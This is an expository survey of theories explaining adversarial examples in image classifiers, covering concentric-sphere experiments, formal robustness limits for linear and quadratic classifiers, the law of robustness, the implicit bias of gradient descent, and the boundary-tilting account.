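Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, including Goodfellow, used artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). Each data point lay on one of two spheres with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model had to tell which. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with an attack that kept each point on its own sphere, so that its true label could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas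 the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

A simpler model showed how such errors arise. Its boundary was an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is the input after a rotation. This model is right everywhere if every α lies between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. With an unlimited supply of training data, it learned such values and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it still made no errors on 20 million random test points, although most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. Coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out in the sum for a typical point, while an attacker can move the point along the axes where they are most wrong. As in the 2014 argument, the trouble comes from adding up many terms, but this model is not linear.

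Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for every possible model. If a model errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

In 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.10 when the error rate is 1%, and about 0.23 when it is 1 in 10 million. Three network designs came close to this limit, so on the spheres the only way to push errors much further away is to make fewer of them.

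On MNIST the limit explains much less. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits but was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit, by cutting across the direction in which digits vary most. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The shape of the data alone cannot explain why the network's errors were about five times closer than they had to be.

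Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a category to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images, and let U be the highest density of that category's images, where 1 means that they are spread evenly over all possible images. A random image from the category is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

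1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The 2018 theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects.) For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99% for any number of pixels. Spread evenly, a change of length 1 alters each input by 0.036 in an MNIST digit and by 0.0026 in a photograph with 150,528 inputs, so the required change per input falls in proportion to 1/√n.

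But real images are not spread evenly. If the images of a category fit into a box half as wide as the whole space along each of 784 axes, U is at least 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula no longer guarantees anything. Shafahi and colleagues showed that the number of pixels need not matter in such cases. They enlarged MNIST by copying pixels and proved that the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier doubles when the image's width doubles. The change per pixel therefore stays the same, as Tanay and Griffin had measured for their linear classifier. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem, but ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool on the larger digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weak training.

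Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 inputs, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Networks trained on the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension, since photographs vary in many more ways than digits do. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets also differ in how hard they are to classify.

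### Photographs at four resolutions

Copying pixels adds inputs without adding detail. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* instead used large images shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. These were pictures of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and computer-generated images that the classifier had to match to one of ten generators. The researchers trained 192 networks, some with defenses, and measured the mean squared change per pixel that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images.

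Larger inputs made the networks easier to fool, but the size of the effect varied with the network and the images. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the number of inputs by 39. For the most robust network at each size, the squared change per pixel needed to fool it fell by a factor of about 6 on the food photographs and more than 20 on the generated images. It would have fallen 39-fold if the change per pixel fell like 1/√n, as it does for networks with random weights. Networks without any defense varied widely. For ResNet-50, the factor was about 8 on the food photographs and about 130 on the generated images.

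The researchers also estimated how much of the space of possible images each category occupies, by fitting a box around its images. They had to create extra images by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals, so the estimates are rough. As resolution rose, the share of the space inside the boxes shrank at least exponentially. With these estimates, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gave a probability below zero, so the theorem cannot explain why the researchers' networks became more vulnerable. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the data's geometry or the networks' design.

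### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin devised a task in which a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. In each image of 100 by 100 pixels, the left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one category and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each kind, and it classified new ones perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left and equal on the right. To fool it, an attacker has to brighten the black half until it is grey, which takes a change of 0.5 in every pixel on that side. Brightening it further turns it white, and the image then really belongs to the other category.

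They conceded that the task is very artificial. A recent result explains why it works and how special it is. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, considered a linear classifier with weights w in a world where the true label also depends on a linear score, with weights w*. They counted only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. Such a perturbation must be perpendicular to w*, so it can use only w⊥, the part of w that is perpendicular to w*. Under an L2 limit of ε, an attack exists exactly when

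ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|.

In the half-noise task, the classifier's weights point the same way as the true ones, so w⊥ is practically zero and no attack exists.

When a linear classifier has many inputs that vary independently and equally, any misalignment between its weights and the true ones makes it easy to fool. If the correlation between the two sets of weights is 0.99, a perturbation a tenth as long as a typical image can fool a classifier with 784 inputs on about 31% of images, and one with 150,528 inputs on practically all of them. Vilucchio and colleagues proved that this share approaches 100% as inputs are added unless the alignment is perfect, though classifiers that use only a few inputs can behave differently. Real pixels are far from independent, so these percentages do not apply to photographs.

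### Visible and invisible changes

Tanay and Griffin also questioned whether linear classifiers on MNIST and deep networks are fooled by the same phenomenon. The MNIST perturbations are easy to see and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that made GoogLeNet label a panda a gibbon was invisible in the photograph and looked like random noise on its own. They concluded that fooling a linear model on digits does little to explain why deep networks fail on photographs.

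Their comparison changes both the images and the model. In the 2013 experiments, it took about the same distortion to fool deep networks and lightly penalized softmax regression on MNIST, so much of the difference may come from the images (digits versus photographs) rather than the models. Linear models can also fail under changes that are hard to see, as Karpathy's weakly penalized ImageNet classifier did. Tanay and Griffin trained a support vector machine without regularization on a version of their half-noise task in which 5% of the images were pure noise. It fitted all the training images, but barely perceptible, noise-like changes fooled it.

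### The claim that survives

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, read the linearity hypothesis as predicting that all linear classifiers have adversarial examples and that more inputs make the problem worse. They credit Tanay and Griffin with showing that both predictions are wrong. The half-noise task refutes the first, but Goodfellow and colleagues also made the more cautious claim that a linear model with enough inputs "can" have adversarial examples. The second is wrong when smooth images are simply enlarged and the linear classifier has smooth weights, but right when most of the products of weights and inputs in the score cancel out, as they do for random weights.

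Linear behavior therefore makes a classifier easy to fool only when the total size of its weights is large compared with a typical score. Adding inputs often makes the total large enough, but not always, because the result also depends on the data and on how the classifier was trained. The 2014 argument does not cover these two factors.

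## What do formal limits on robustness say about the cause?

Fawzi and colleagues proved limits on robustness in 2015, in the same paper as their √d theorem on random noise. The limits depend on the data and the type of classifier, but not on how the classifier is trained. For example, if even the best linear classifier for a set of images is easy to fool, better training cannot make a linear classifier robust on those images. They concluded that adversarial examples exist because classifiers are not flexible enough for the task.

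Their framework compares risk, R, which is the share of images a classifier mislabels, with adversarial robustness, ρ_adv, which is again the average L2 distance to the decision boundary. A classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label has no decision boundary, so no attacker can change its output, but it mislabels every image from any other class.

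### Reading the brightness instead of the line

Fawzi and colleagues built a small task to show the difference. Each image is a square of d pixels with one white line on a black background, vertical in the first category and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first category and darker by a in the second.

A person would sort these images by the direction of the line, but no linear classifier can. The vertical-line images add up to the same uniform picture as the horizontal-line images, so without the tint any linear score has the same average in both categories.

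With the tint, a linear classifier can be perfect. It adds up all the pixels, divides by √d and subtracts 1:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d)/√d − 1.

The line has √d white pixels, so it contributes exactly 1, which the subtraction removes. The tint contributes √d·a in the first category and −√d·a in the second, so the sign of the score is always right. The weights have a length of 1, so the distance to the boundary, which an attacker can cover by removing the tint, is also √d·a. For 28 by 28 images with a tint of 0.001, that distance is 0.028, while the nearest image with a line in the other direction is more than 7 away.

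A quadratic classifier, which can multiply pixels together, can use the direction of the line. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, let x₁ and x₂ be the left column from top to bottom, and x₃ and x₄ the right column. Fawzi and colleagues used

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄,

which equals (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). The tint cancels out in both differences. The score is 1 for either vertical line and −1 for either horizontal one. The smallest change that reaches the boundary takes half the brightness of one pixel in the line and moves it to the pixel diagonally opposite, which leaves an image halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line. Its length is 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the tint. The linear classifier's robustness on the same images is 2a, or 0.1 for a tint of 0.05.

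No accurate classifier could have a robustness much above 0.71 here, because the nearest image of the other category is about 1.41 away and the boundary has to pass between them. Both classifiers have zero risk, but one is seven times as robust as the other. The tint is an early example of what Ilyas and colleagues later called a useful but non-robust feature.

### The limit for linear classifiers

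For linear classifiers in general, let m₁ and m₂ be the average images of the two categories, p₁ and p₂ the shares of images in each, and M the length of the longest image. Fawzi and colleagues proved that any linear classifier, except one that gives every image the same label, satisfies

ρ_adv ≤ ‖p₁m₁ − p₂m₂‖₂ + M(|p₁ − p₂| + 4R).

If the categories are equally common, |p₁ − p₂| is zero and the first term is half the distance between the average images. They call the full distance the distinguishability of the two categories for linear classifiers.

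The proof is short. Suppose the categories are equally common and the classifier f(x) = w·x + b makes no mistakes. The distance from an image to the boundary is then f(x)/‖w‖₂ in the first category and −f(x)/‖w‖₂ in the second. Because f is linear, its average over a category is its value at the average image. The average distance is therefore

w·(m₁ − m₂) / (2‖w‖₂),

which is at most ½‖m₁ − m₂‖₂, since a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. A mislabelled image enters this average with the wrong sign, so one has to add back twice its distance to the boundary. No image is more than 2M from the boundary, so the mistakes add at most 4MR.

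In the line task, the average images of the two classes differ by 2a in every pixel. The robustness of a perfectly accurate linear classifier is at most half the length of that difference, which is √d·a. The pixel-adding classifier reaches this limit.

According to the theorem, an accurate linear classifier is not robust when the categories it separates have nearly the same average. Two categories can be easy to tell apart image by image and still have nearly the same average, because the objects in them vary in position, angle and shape. The classifier then has to rely on the small difference between the averages.

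### What quadratic classifiers can use

A quadratic classifier f(x) = xᵀAx gives a weight to every product of two pixels, so what matters is how the average products differ between the categories. Let C₁ and C₂ be the tables of these averages. For images with a length of at most 1, the limit becomes

ρ_adv ≤ 2√(K‖p₁C₁ − p₂C₂‖₊ + 2KR),

where ‖·‖₊ stands for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. K is a cap on how lopsided the classifier may be, meaning the ratio between its strongest response in favor of one category and its strongest response in favor of the other.

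Two categories with the same average image can have very different average products of pixel pairs. In the 2 by 2 line images, the two pixels of a column always match if the line is vertical and always differ if it is horizontal. As the tint a shrinks to zero, the distance between the average images, 4a, also shrinks to zero, but the nuclear norm of C₁ − C₂, 2 + 8a, approaches 2.

This limit does not rule out robust quadratic classifiers, but it does not show that any exist. For the line images, the limit is at least 2, which is more than the distance between a vertical and a horizontal line.

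Both limits follow from one general result, which assumes that images with scores near zero lie near the boundary. Specifically, an image x with score f(x) must be at a distance of at most τ|f(x)|^γ from the boundary, for some constants τ and γ. The exponent γ is 1 for linear classifiers and ½ for quadratic ones. Piecewise linear functions, including ReLU networks, also meet the condition with γ = 1. But deriving a limit for a particular kind of network requires an explicit value of τ, which Fawzi and colleagues left to future work.

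### Digits, airplanes and cars

They then compared the adversarial robustness of five support vector machines on the two tasks from their noise tests, telling 4s from 5s and airplanes from cars, again with images of length 1. Smaller widths make the radial basis function (RBF) classifiers more flexible.

| Support vector machine | Test error, digits | ρ_adv, digits | Test error, photographs | ρ_adv, photographs |
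|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

They compared each classifier's robustness with the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other category, which was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. On the digits, the most flexible classifier was the most accurate and the most robust, with a boundary nearly halfway to the other category. Every classifier was fragile on the photographs.

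Fawzi and colleagues thought the linear classifier's fragility on digits unsurprising given their theorem, because the distinguishability term was only 0.14. But the classifier mislabelled 4.8% of the training digits, so the full limit is 0.14 + 4 × 0.048, or about 0.33. This is four times the classifier's measured robustness and slightly above the robustness of the best nonlinear classifier. Taken literally, then, the theorem does not rule out a linear classifier as robust as any in the table. For the photographs, the training error of 14.5% raises the limit to 0.64, well above the distance between the categories.

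The limit is this loose because the proof assumes that every misclassified image lies as far from the boundary as possible. Misclassified digits probably lie close to it. If their average distance were 0.05, the correction for mistakes would be about 0.005 instead of 0.19, and the limit would be roughly 0.15. So the closeness of the average images probably explains much of the linear classifier's weakness, though the theorem as stated does not prove it.

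The quadratic limits on robustness are 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, even without the term for mistakes. Both are larger than the distance between the categories, which already limits the robustness of any classifier that labels all its training images correctly. The quadratic limits therefore do not constrain the quadratic classifiers in the table.

### Is inflexibility the cause?

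Fawzi and colleagues partly agree with the 2014 linearity paper. Goodfellow and colleagues also thought linear models were too weak to resist small perturbations, but argued that a network with enough hidden units could resist them. Szegedy and colleagues had instead blamed the counter-intuitive behavior of deep networks on their expressiveness, which is nearly the opposite of inflexibility.

The digit results support the flexibility account, but the photograph results do not. Four nonlinear classifiers were more accurate than the linear one on photographs, and only the most flexible of them was any more robust. Fawzi and colleagues suggested using a still more flexible classifier or finding a better way to train the existing ones. However, if every fragile classifier counts as not flexible enough, no experiment can contradict the account, so a fair test needs a measure of flexibility that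 does not depend on robustness.

For neural networks, they tested the effects of depth and breadth. They trained networks with one, two and three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and stopped each at an error rate of about 35%. Robustness rose markedly from one layer to two but hardly at all from two to three. Adding filters to a one-layer network made almost no difference. On ImageNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 could both be fooled by changes with a norm of about 0.3% of the image's norm. The 2013 experiments had also suggested that depth gives limited protection, since deep MNIST networks failed at about the same distortion as lightly penalized softmax regression.

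### Counting parameters

A network's number of adjustable weights is another measure of its flexibility. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose that a model with p parameters learns from n examples with d inputs each, and that the labels contain some random noise. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, then, apart from logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

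√(nd/p).

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but a model of that size must have a Lipschitz constant of order √d. Keeping the constant independent of d takes about nd parameters.

The proof is simplest when the labels are random, each +1 or −1. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as many high-dimensional distributions do, including the bell curve. This means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the probability that it outputs one of the two labels must be below about exp(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters amounts to roughly e^p different functions, so we can expect one of them to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

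The requirement is close to the best possible, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough to store every training example and build a function with a smooth bump around each. The Lipschitz constant of this function does not grow with d.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with adversarial training experiments on MNIST from 2018. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Under the law, a network would need 1 to 10 million parameters, counting only the directions in which digits actually vary, which they estimated at 15 to 150. For ImageNet, it would need 10 to 100 billion, while the networks that researchers were then training for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called these comparisons highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the right number of dimensions or level of noise.

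The law is also less relevant to adversarial examples than its name suggests, because the Lipschitz constant need not reflect how steep a model is near photographs. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) removed this weakness by using the average distance to the decision boundary, ρ_adv, instead. They proved that, for data with a typical length of 1, a classifier that fits noisy labels too closely has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)). When p is about equal to n, this bound is about 1/√d, the same order as the average distance for a linear classifier with random weights.

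Their experiments support a link between size and robustness. They trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, and the average distance to the decision boundary grew with width before leveling off. Fawzi and colleagues had found no such effect of width, perhaps because they stopped training while their networks still misclassified a third of the images. The law applies only to models that fit their training data very closely.

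The factor of d depends on the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption of isoperimetry. According to Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, this leaves, for arbitrary bounded data, a bound of order √(n/p), which no longer requires d times as many parameters as examples. Peter relaxed other assumptions and extended the law to models with several outputs and to examples that depend on one another.

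Bubeck and Sellke's law assumes that no weight is enormous, and they constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that break it. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with weights of any size if their activation function consists of straight pieces, as ReLU does.

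These theorems all give conditions a model must meet to be robust, but none proves that a large enough model will be robust. Peter describes a 2023 analysis of random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. These models stayed fragile no matter how many parameters they had.

### What training picks

A network that can be robust may still come out of training fragile. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* has a worked example that shows why. There are d training examples, and example i has the value √d in input i and zero everywhere else. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per example, fit the labels exactly:

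- The first network's unit for example xⱼ computes max(0, 2xⱼ·x/d − 1).
- The second network's unit computes max(0, xⱼ·x/d).

Both networks add the units for the positive examples and subtract the rest.

In the first network, the −1 keeps every unit inactive except the one for the current example. An attacker has to switch off that unit or activate others, and either takes a change of length at least √d/2, which is 14 for 784 inputs. In the second network, the other units sit exactly at the threshold where they begin to respond, so an attacker can activate all the units for the opposite label at once. Each shifts the output by only 4/d, but together they shift it by 2, from 1 to −1. This takes a change of length 2.8, however many inputs there are. The 2014 argument about many small contributions applies here to hidden units instead of pixels.

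Training favors the second network's kind of solution. Earlier work had shown that once a ReLU network labels all its training data correctly, gradient descent with very small steps and a logistic loss moves toward solutions that fit the labels with small weights. Such a preference among networks that all fit the data is called implicit bias. The second network's weights are half as large as the first's, and it has no constants. The 2022 paper proves that every solution this process can lead to is fragile when the examples are few and nearly perpendicular.

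In the paper's experiments, networks remained vulnerable even when these conditions were not met. The researchers trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, far more than the theorem allows, and a single short perturbation still changed the predicted labels of at least 92% of them. Networks with 100 hidden units were as fragile as networks with 8,000. The points had random labels and no structure to learn, which may explain the apparent conflict with the results of von Berg and colleagues.

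Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the proof to new examples and to much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centers of length √d. A network with one unit per cluster can be accurate and withstand any change shorter than √d/8. Training a network of any width also makes it accurate, but a change of order √(d/k) fools it on almost every new example. With 100 clusters, that is about a tenth of √d, ignoring constant factors.

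The trained network is fragile because it responds to the directions of all k clusters at once, as a linear classifier would, while the robust network responds only to the nearest cluster. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it works on every example and on every two-layer network that training could produce. The reference linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 to explain transfer would behave the same way.

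These results weaken the flexibility account, because the networks are flexible enough to be robust. But the results assume a narrow setting of two-layer networks, two categories, and training until the loss is nearly zero. A linear classifier can also separate the clusters of Frei and colleagues, so a network can succeed on them by acting like one, which would not work on the line images without a tint.

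Changing the activation function can reverse the outcome. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, describe a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient descent with very small steps finds robust solutions on clustered data if the units use a polynomial version of ReLU. They also ask how long training takes to find a robust solution when it moves toward one. Their network has two ReLU units and is trained on two examples, at −1 and +1, so the most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary there, but its distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

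Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be just as slow, but they did not prove it. Slow progress toward the best boundary also does not make a network easy to fool. The starting weights determine how far the boundary is from 0 at any given step, and if that distance is small, the boundary is close to the best position long before training ends.

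## What does the boundary-tilting account claim?

Training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the same data. Tanay and Griffin described a similar outcome for linear classifiers in 2016. They had rejected the linearity hypothesis, so they needed another explanation for the puzzle raised in 2013, that a classifier can be right about almost every image yet wrong about a slightly altered copy of each.

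In the boundary-tilting account, the images in a training or test set fill only a thin sheet of image space, called the data manifold, while the decision boundary extends beyond it. The manifold is like a sheet of paper with the 3s on its left half and the 7s on its right, and the boundary is like a wall. A wall that stands upright on the middle line separates the digits well. If the wall leans over until it is almost flat, it still meets the paper along the same line, so every digit on the paper keeps its label. But the wall now passes just above one half of the paper and just below the other, so a tiny step off the paper toward it crosses it.

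A tilted boundary can produce adversarial examples without pockets or curves. In a two-dimensional drawing, random noise would often push a point across it, but in hundreds of dimensions this seldom happens, as with any flat boundary.

### From mirror images to an angle

Tanay and Griffin used the nearest centroid classifier as their standard of comparison. It assigns an image to the class whose average is closer, so its weight vector points from one class average to the other and its boundary lies halfway between them.

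Take any other linear classifier, with a weight vector c of length 1, and let d(x) be the distance from image x to the boundary, counted as negative on one side. Moving x straight to the boundary and the same distance beyond it gives its mirror image,

m(x) = x − 2d(x)c.

The classifier is as confident about the mirror image as about the original, but gives it the opposite label. By Tanay and Griffin's strict definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples if mirroring turns each class exactly into the other. Their half-noise task meets this condition, because the mirror image of a picture with a black half is a picture with a white half.

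Real classes never match so neatly, so they also defined the strength of the adversarial examples. If i and j are the average images of the two classes, the strength is

s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ).

Adversarial strength is an angle. It is zero when the mirror image of the average 3 across the classifier's boundary is the average 7, and it approaches 90 degrees as the distance between the average 3 and its mirror image shrinks toward zero.

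When the boundary passes midway between the two averages, this expression reduces to the deviation angle δ, the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest centroid classifier. Let D be the distance between the averages. The average 3 is (D/2)·cos δ from the boundary, so its mirror image is D·cos δ from the average 3. The mirror image is D·sin δ from the average 7. Dividing the second distance by the first gives tan δ, whose arctangent is δ. If the boundary is off center, the classifier is easier to fool on one class than on the other.

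The angle also determines the images' average distance from the boundary, which is (D/2)·cos δ if distances for mislabelled images count as negative. Fawzi and colleagues used the same average in their proof about linear classifiers, and their limit for an accurate classifier corresponds to an angle of zero.

### Tilting at almost no cost

A large angle would matter little if it always came with poor accuracy. Tanay and Griffin showed that it need not. They tilted a boundary toward a direction z in which the images hardly vary and calculated the share of images whose labels change. For data that follow a bell curve centered on the boundary, that share is

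(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁) ],

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the tilt before and after, v_z is the variance of the data along z, and v is their variance in the direction the boundary faced before it leaned toward z. If the two variances are equal, the data form a round cloud, and the share of points between two lines through its center is the angle between the lines divided by π. Flattening the cloud along z changes the angle of each line, and the square root corrects for that.

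In the worked example, the variance of the images along one direction, z, is a millionth of the variance along the other. Because the images vary so little along z, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image. Tilting it to 89.4 degrees would bring it more than 90 times closer than at 9 degrees and change about 3% of the labels.

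If the data do not vary along z, tilting the boundary along z changes no labels. So for any linear classifier, there is another that is equally accurate but has arbitrarily strong adversarial examples. If the data do vary along z, that variation limits how close an accurate boundary can be to the average image of a class. The distance between them, measured along the weights, must be more than about one standard deviation, or the classifier will mislabel many images of that class.

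### Three types of adversarial example

The calculation shows that a fragile boundary can be accurate, but not that training would choose one. To separate necessary tilting from needless tilting, Tanay and Griffin compared linear classifiers by deviation angle and error rate, and sorted their adversarial examples into three types:

- Type 0 affects even the nearest centroid classifier, which has the smallest possible angle.
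- Type 1 affects classifiers whose boundary leans no further than that of the most accurate linear classifier. The tilt makes them easier to fool, but it can also make them more accurate.
- Type 2 affects classifiers whose boundary leans further than that. Some other linear classifier is at least as accurate and harder to fool.

Type 2 is the puzzling case because a training method has no obvious reason to produce an inferior boundary. Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting was the cause and tested this with linear support vector machines on the 3s and 7s of MNIST, at seven strengths of regularization. The angle grew as regularization weakened. Test error was lowest at a middle setting. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero while test error rose.

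The table gives their angles as a fraction of a right angle. The last column gives the average distance to the boundary as a fraction of the largest possible distance, calculated from the cosine formula.

| Support vector machine | Deviation angle | Relative distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 3s and 7s, strongest regularization | 0.048 | 1.00 |
| 3s and 7s, weakest regularization | 0.92 | 0.13 |
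| 3s and 7s, each pixel rescaled first | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 3s and 7s, after PCA whitening | 1.00 | almost 0 |
| Half-noise task with 5% random images, regularized | 0.032 | 1.00 |
| Half-noise task with 5% random images, not regularized | 0.97 | 0.05 |

To see where the weights pointed, they also sorted the 783 directions perpendicular to the line between the class averages by how much the digits vary along them. With strong to moderate regularization, the weights leaned toward directions of high variance. With weak regularization, they leaned toward directions of low variance and began to look like random noise. At the most accurate setting, each group of directions received weight roughly in proportion to the spread of the data along it. No support vector machine leaned toward directions in which the digits do not vary at all, because those directions don't help fit a noisy image.

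Ordinary regularization worked only on raw pixels. PCA whitening, a common preprocessing step, rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified these traces until they dominated the weights. Perturbations on the order of 10⁻¹⁸, far smaller than an ordinary image file can record, could then change the label. Setting a minimum variance for rescaling would avoid this extreme artifact. The classifier was as sensitive to random changes as to chosen ones, but it still misclassified only 1.5% of the test digits.

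### Why weak regularization tilts the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explained the link between regularization and angle. A linear classifier's score is the length of its weight vector times the distance to the boundary. The logistic loss for an image x with label y is therefore

ζ(−‖w‖ · y · d(x)),

where ζ is the softplus function, and y·d(x) is positive if the label is right. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not move the boundary, but it changes how the loss treats each image.

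If the weights are large, the loss is near zero for almost every correctly classified image and rises linearly with distance past the boundary for the others. Training then reduces the total distance by which images lie on the wrong side, and tilts the boundary to capture a few stray images. If the weights are small, the loss is close to ln 2 − ½‖w‖·y·d(x) for every image. Training then maximizes the average distance to the boundary, (D/2)·cos δ, which brings the angle δ to zero. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which moves training toward maximizing the average distance.

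Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on every pair of MNIST digits, with 81 strengths of regularization for each pair. Whether the boundary tilted strongly depended on how hard the two digits were to separate, as in 7s and 9s compared with 0s and 1s. Too much regularization was also harmful. The average distance to the boundary does not depend on the constant term in the score, so the boundary can have the right direction but the wrong position.

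### Do deep networks overfit in this way?

Type 2 perturbations are faint and look like noise, just as the perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs do. Because of this resemblance, Tanay and Griffin hypothesized in 2016 that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also of type 2 and come from a curved equivalent of boundary tilting. They ran no experiments on deep networks, and their formulas do not apply to curved boundaries, which have no single angle. They suggested that suitable regularization might fix the problem, but also that regularizing deep networks effectively might be impossible.

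Several findings count against overfitting as the main cause. Perturbations transfer even between networks trained on separate sets of digit images, which should not overfit to the same accidental patterns. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues also suggests that the fragile directions carry real information about the categories. If so, a boundary that tilts toward them gains accuracy, and the adversarial examples would be type 1. The support vector machine results also leave the role of overfitting in doubt. Rescaling each pixel gave a test error of 1.2%, slightly better than without rescaling, at an angle of 0.95. Nobody knows the smallest angle that allows such accuracy, so we can't tell whether this classifier tilts further than it needs to. Tanay and Griffin conceded that type 1 examples can be very strong on some problems.

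Galloway and colleagues, who included Tanay, tested weight decay on networks in 2018. It had helped their logistic regression on 3s and 7s. A version with random starting weights and strong L2 decay misclassified 64% of the digits after FGSM, and one with L1 decay 43%, both with about 4% error on unaltered digits. They then trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without L2 weight decay, and attacked both with projected gradient descent. For changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps, the network with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate. For larger changes, the network without it was more accurate, though its accuracy had already fallen to around 15%. They apparently also trained both networks on adversarial examples, so the test measures what weight decay adds to adversarial training, and the benefit was small.

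The same network did better on a disturbance that neither training method had targeted. When the researchers randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values, it classified 63% of the photographs correctly, compared with 32% for a much larger adversarially trained network. Weight decay seems to make networks more robust in general without removing adversarial examples, so it achieves less than the overfitting hypothesis predicted.

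### Errors beside the data and errors on it

Later work kept the idea of a thin sheet of data but not the claim about overfitting. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) developed the idea without relying on linear classifiers. They attributed much of the vulnerability to the codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the number in which the data vary. If MNIST digits vary in about 20 of 784 dimensions, the codimension is about 764, and an attacker has that many perpendicular directions that lead off the data.

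A robust classifier must be right throughout a tube around the data manifold that contains every point within ε of it. This tube has all 784 dimensions of the input space, even though the manifold may have only 20. Test images come only from the manifold, so a classifier can get all of them right and still be wrong in much of the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell sampled artificial data densely enough for a network to classify the whole manifold correctly, and found that adversarial examples remained. In the concentric-spheres study, by contrast, the errors lay on the data surface itself.

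They also showed that the best boundary depends on the norm. For two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary against L2 attacks lies 0.15 from the inner sphere. By their formula, the best boundary against max-norm attacks comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere at some points. A network trained to resist one kind of attack may therefore fail against the other without having overfitted. They also proved that training on small balls around the training points is an inefficient way to fill the tube, and that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point can do so with far less data.

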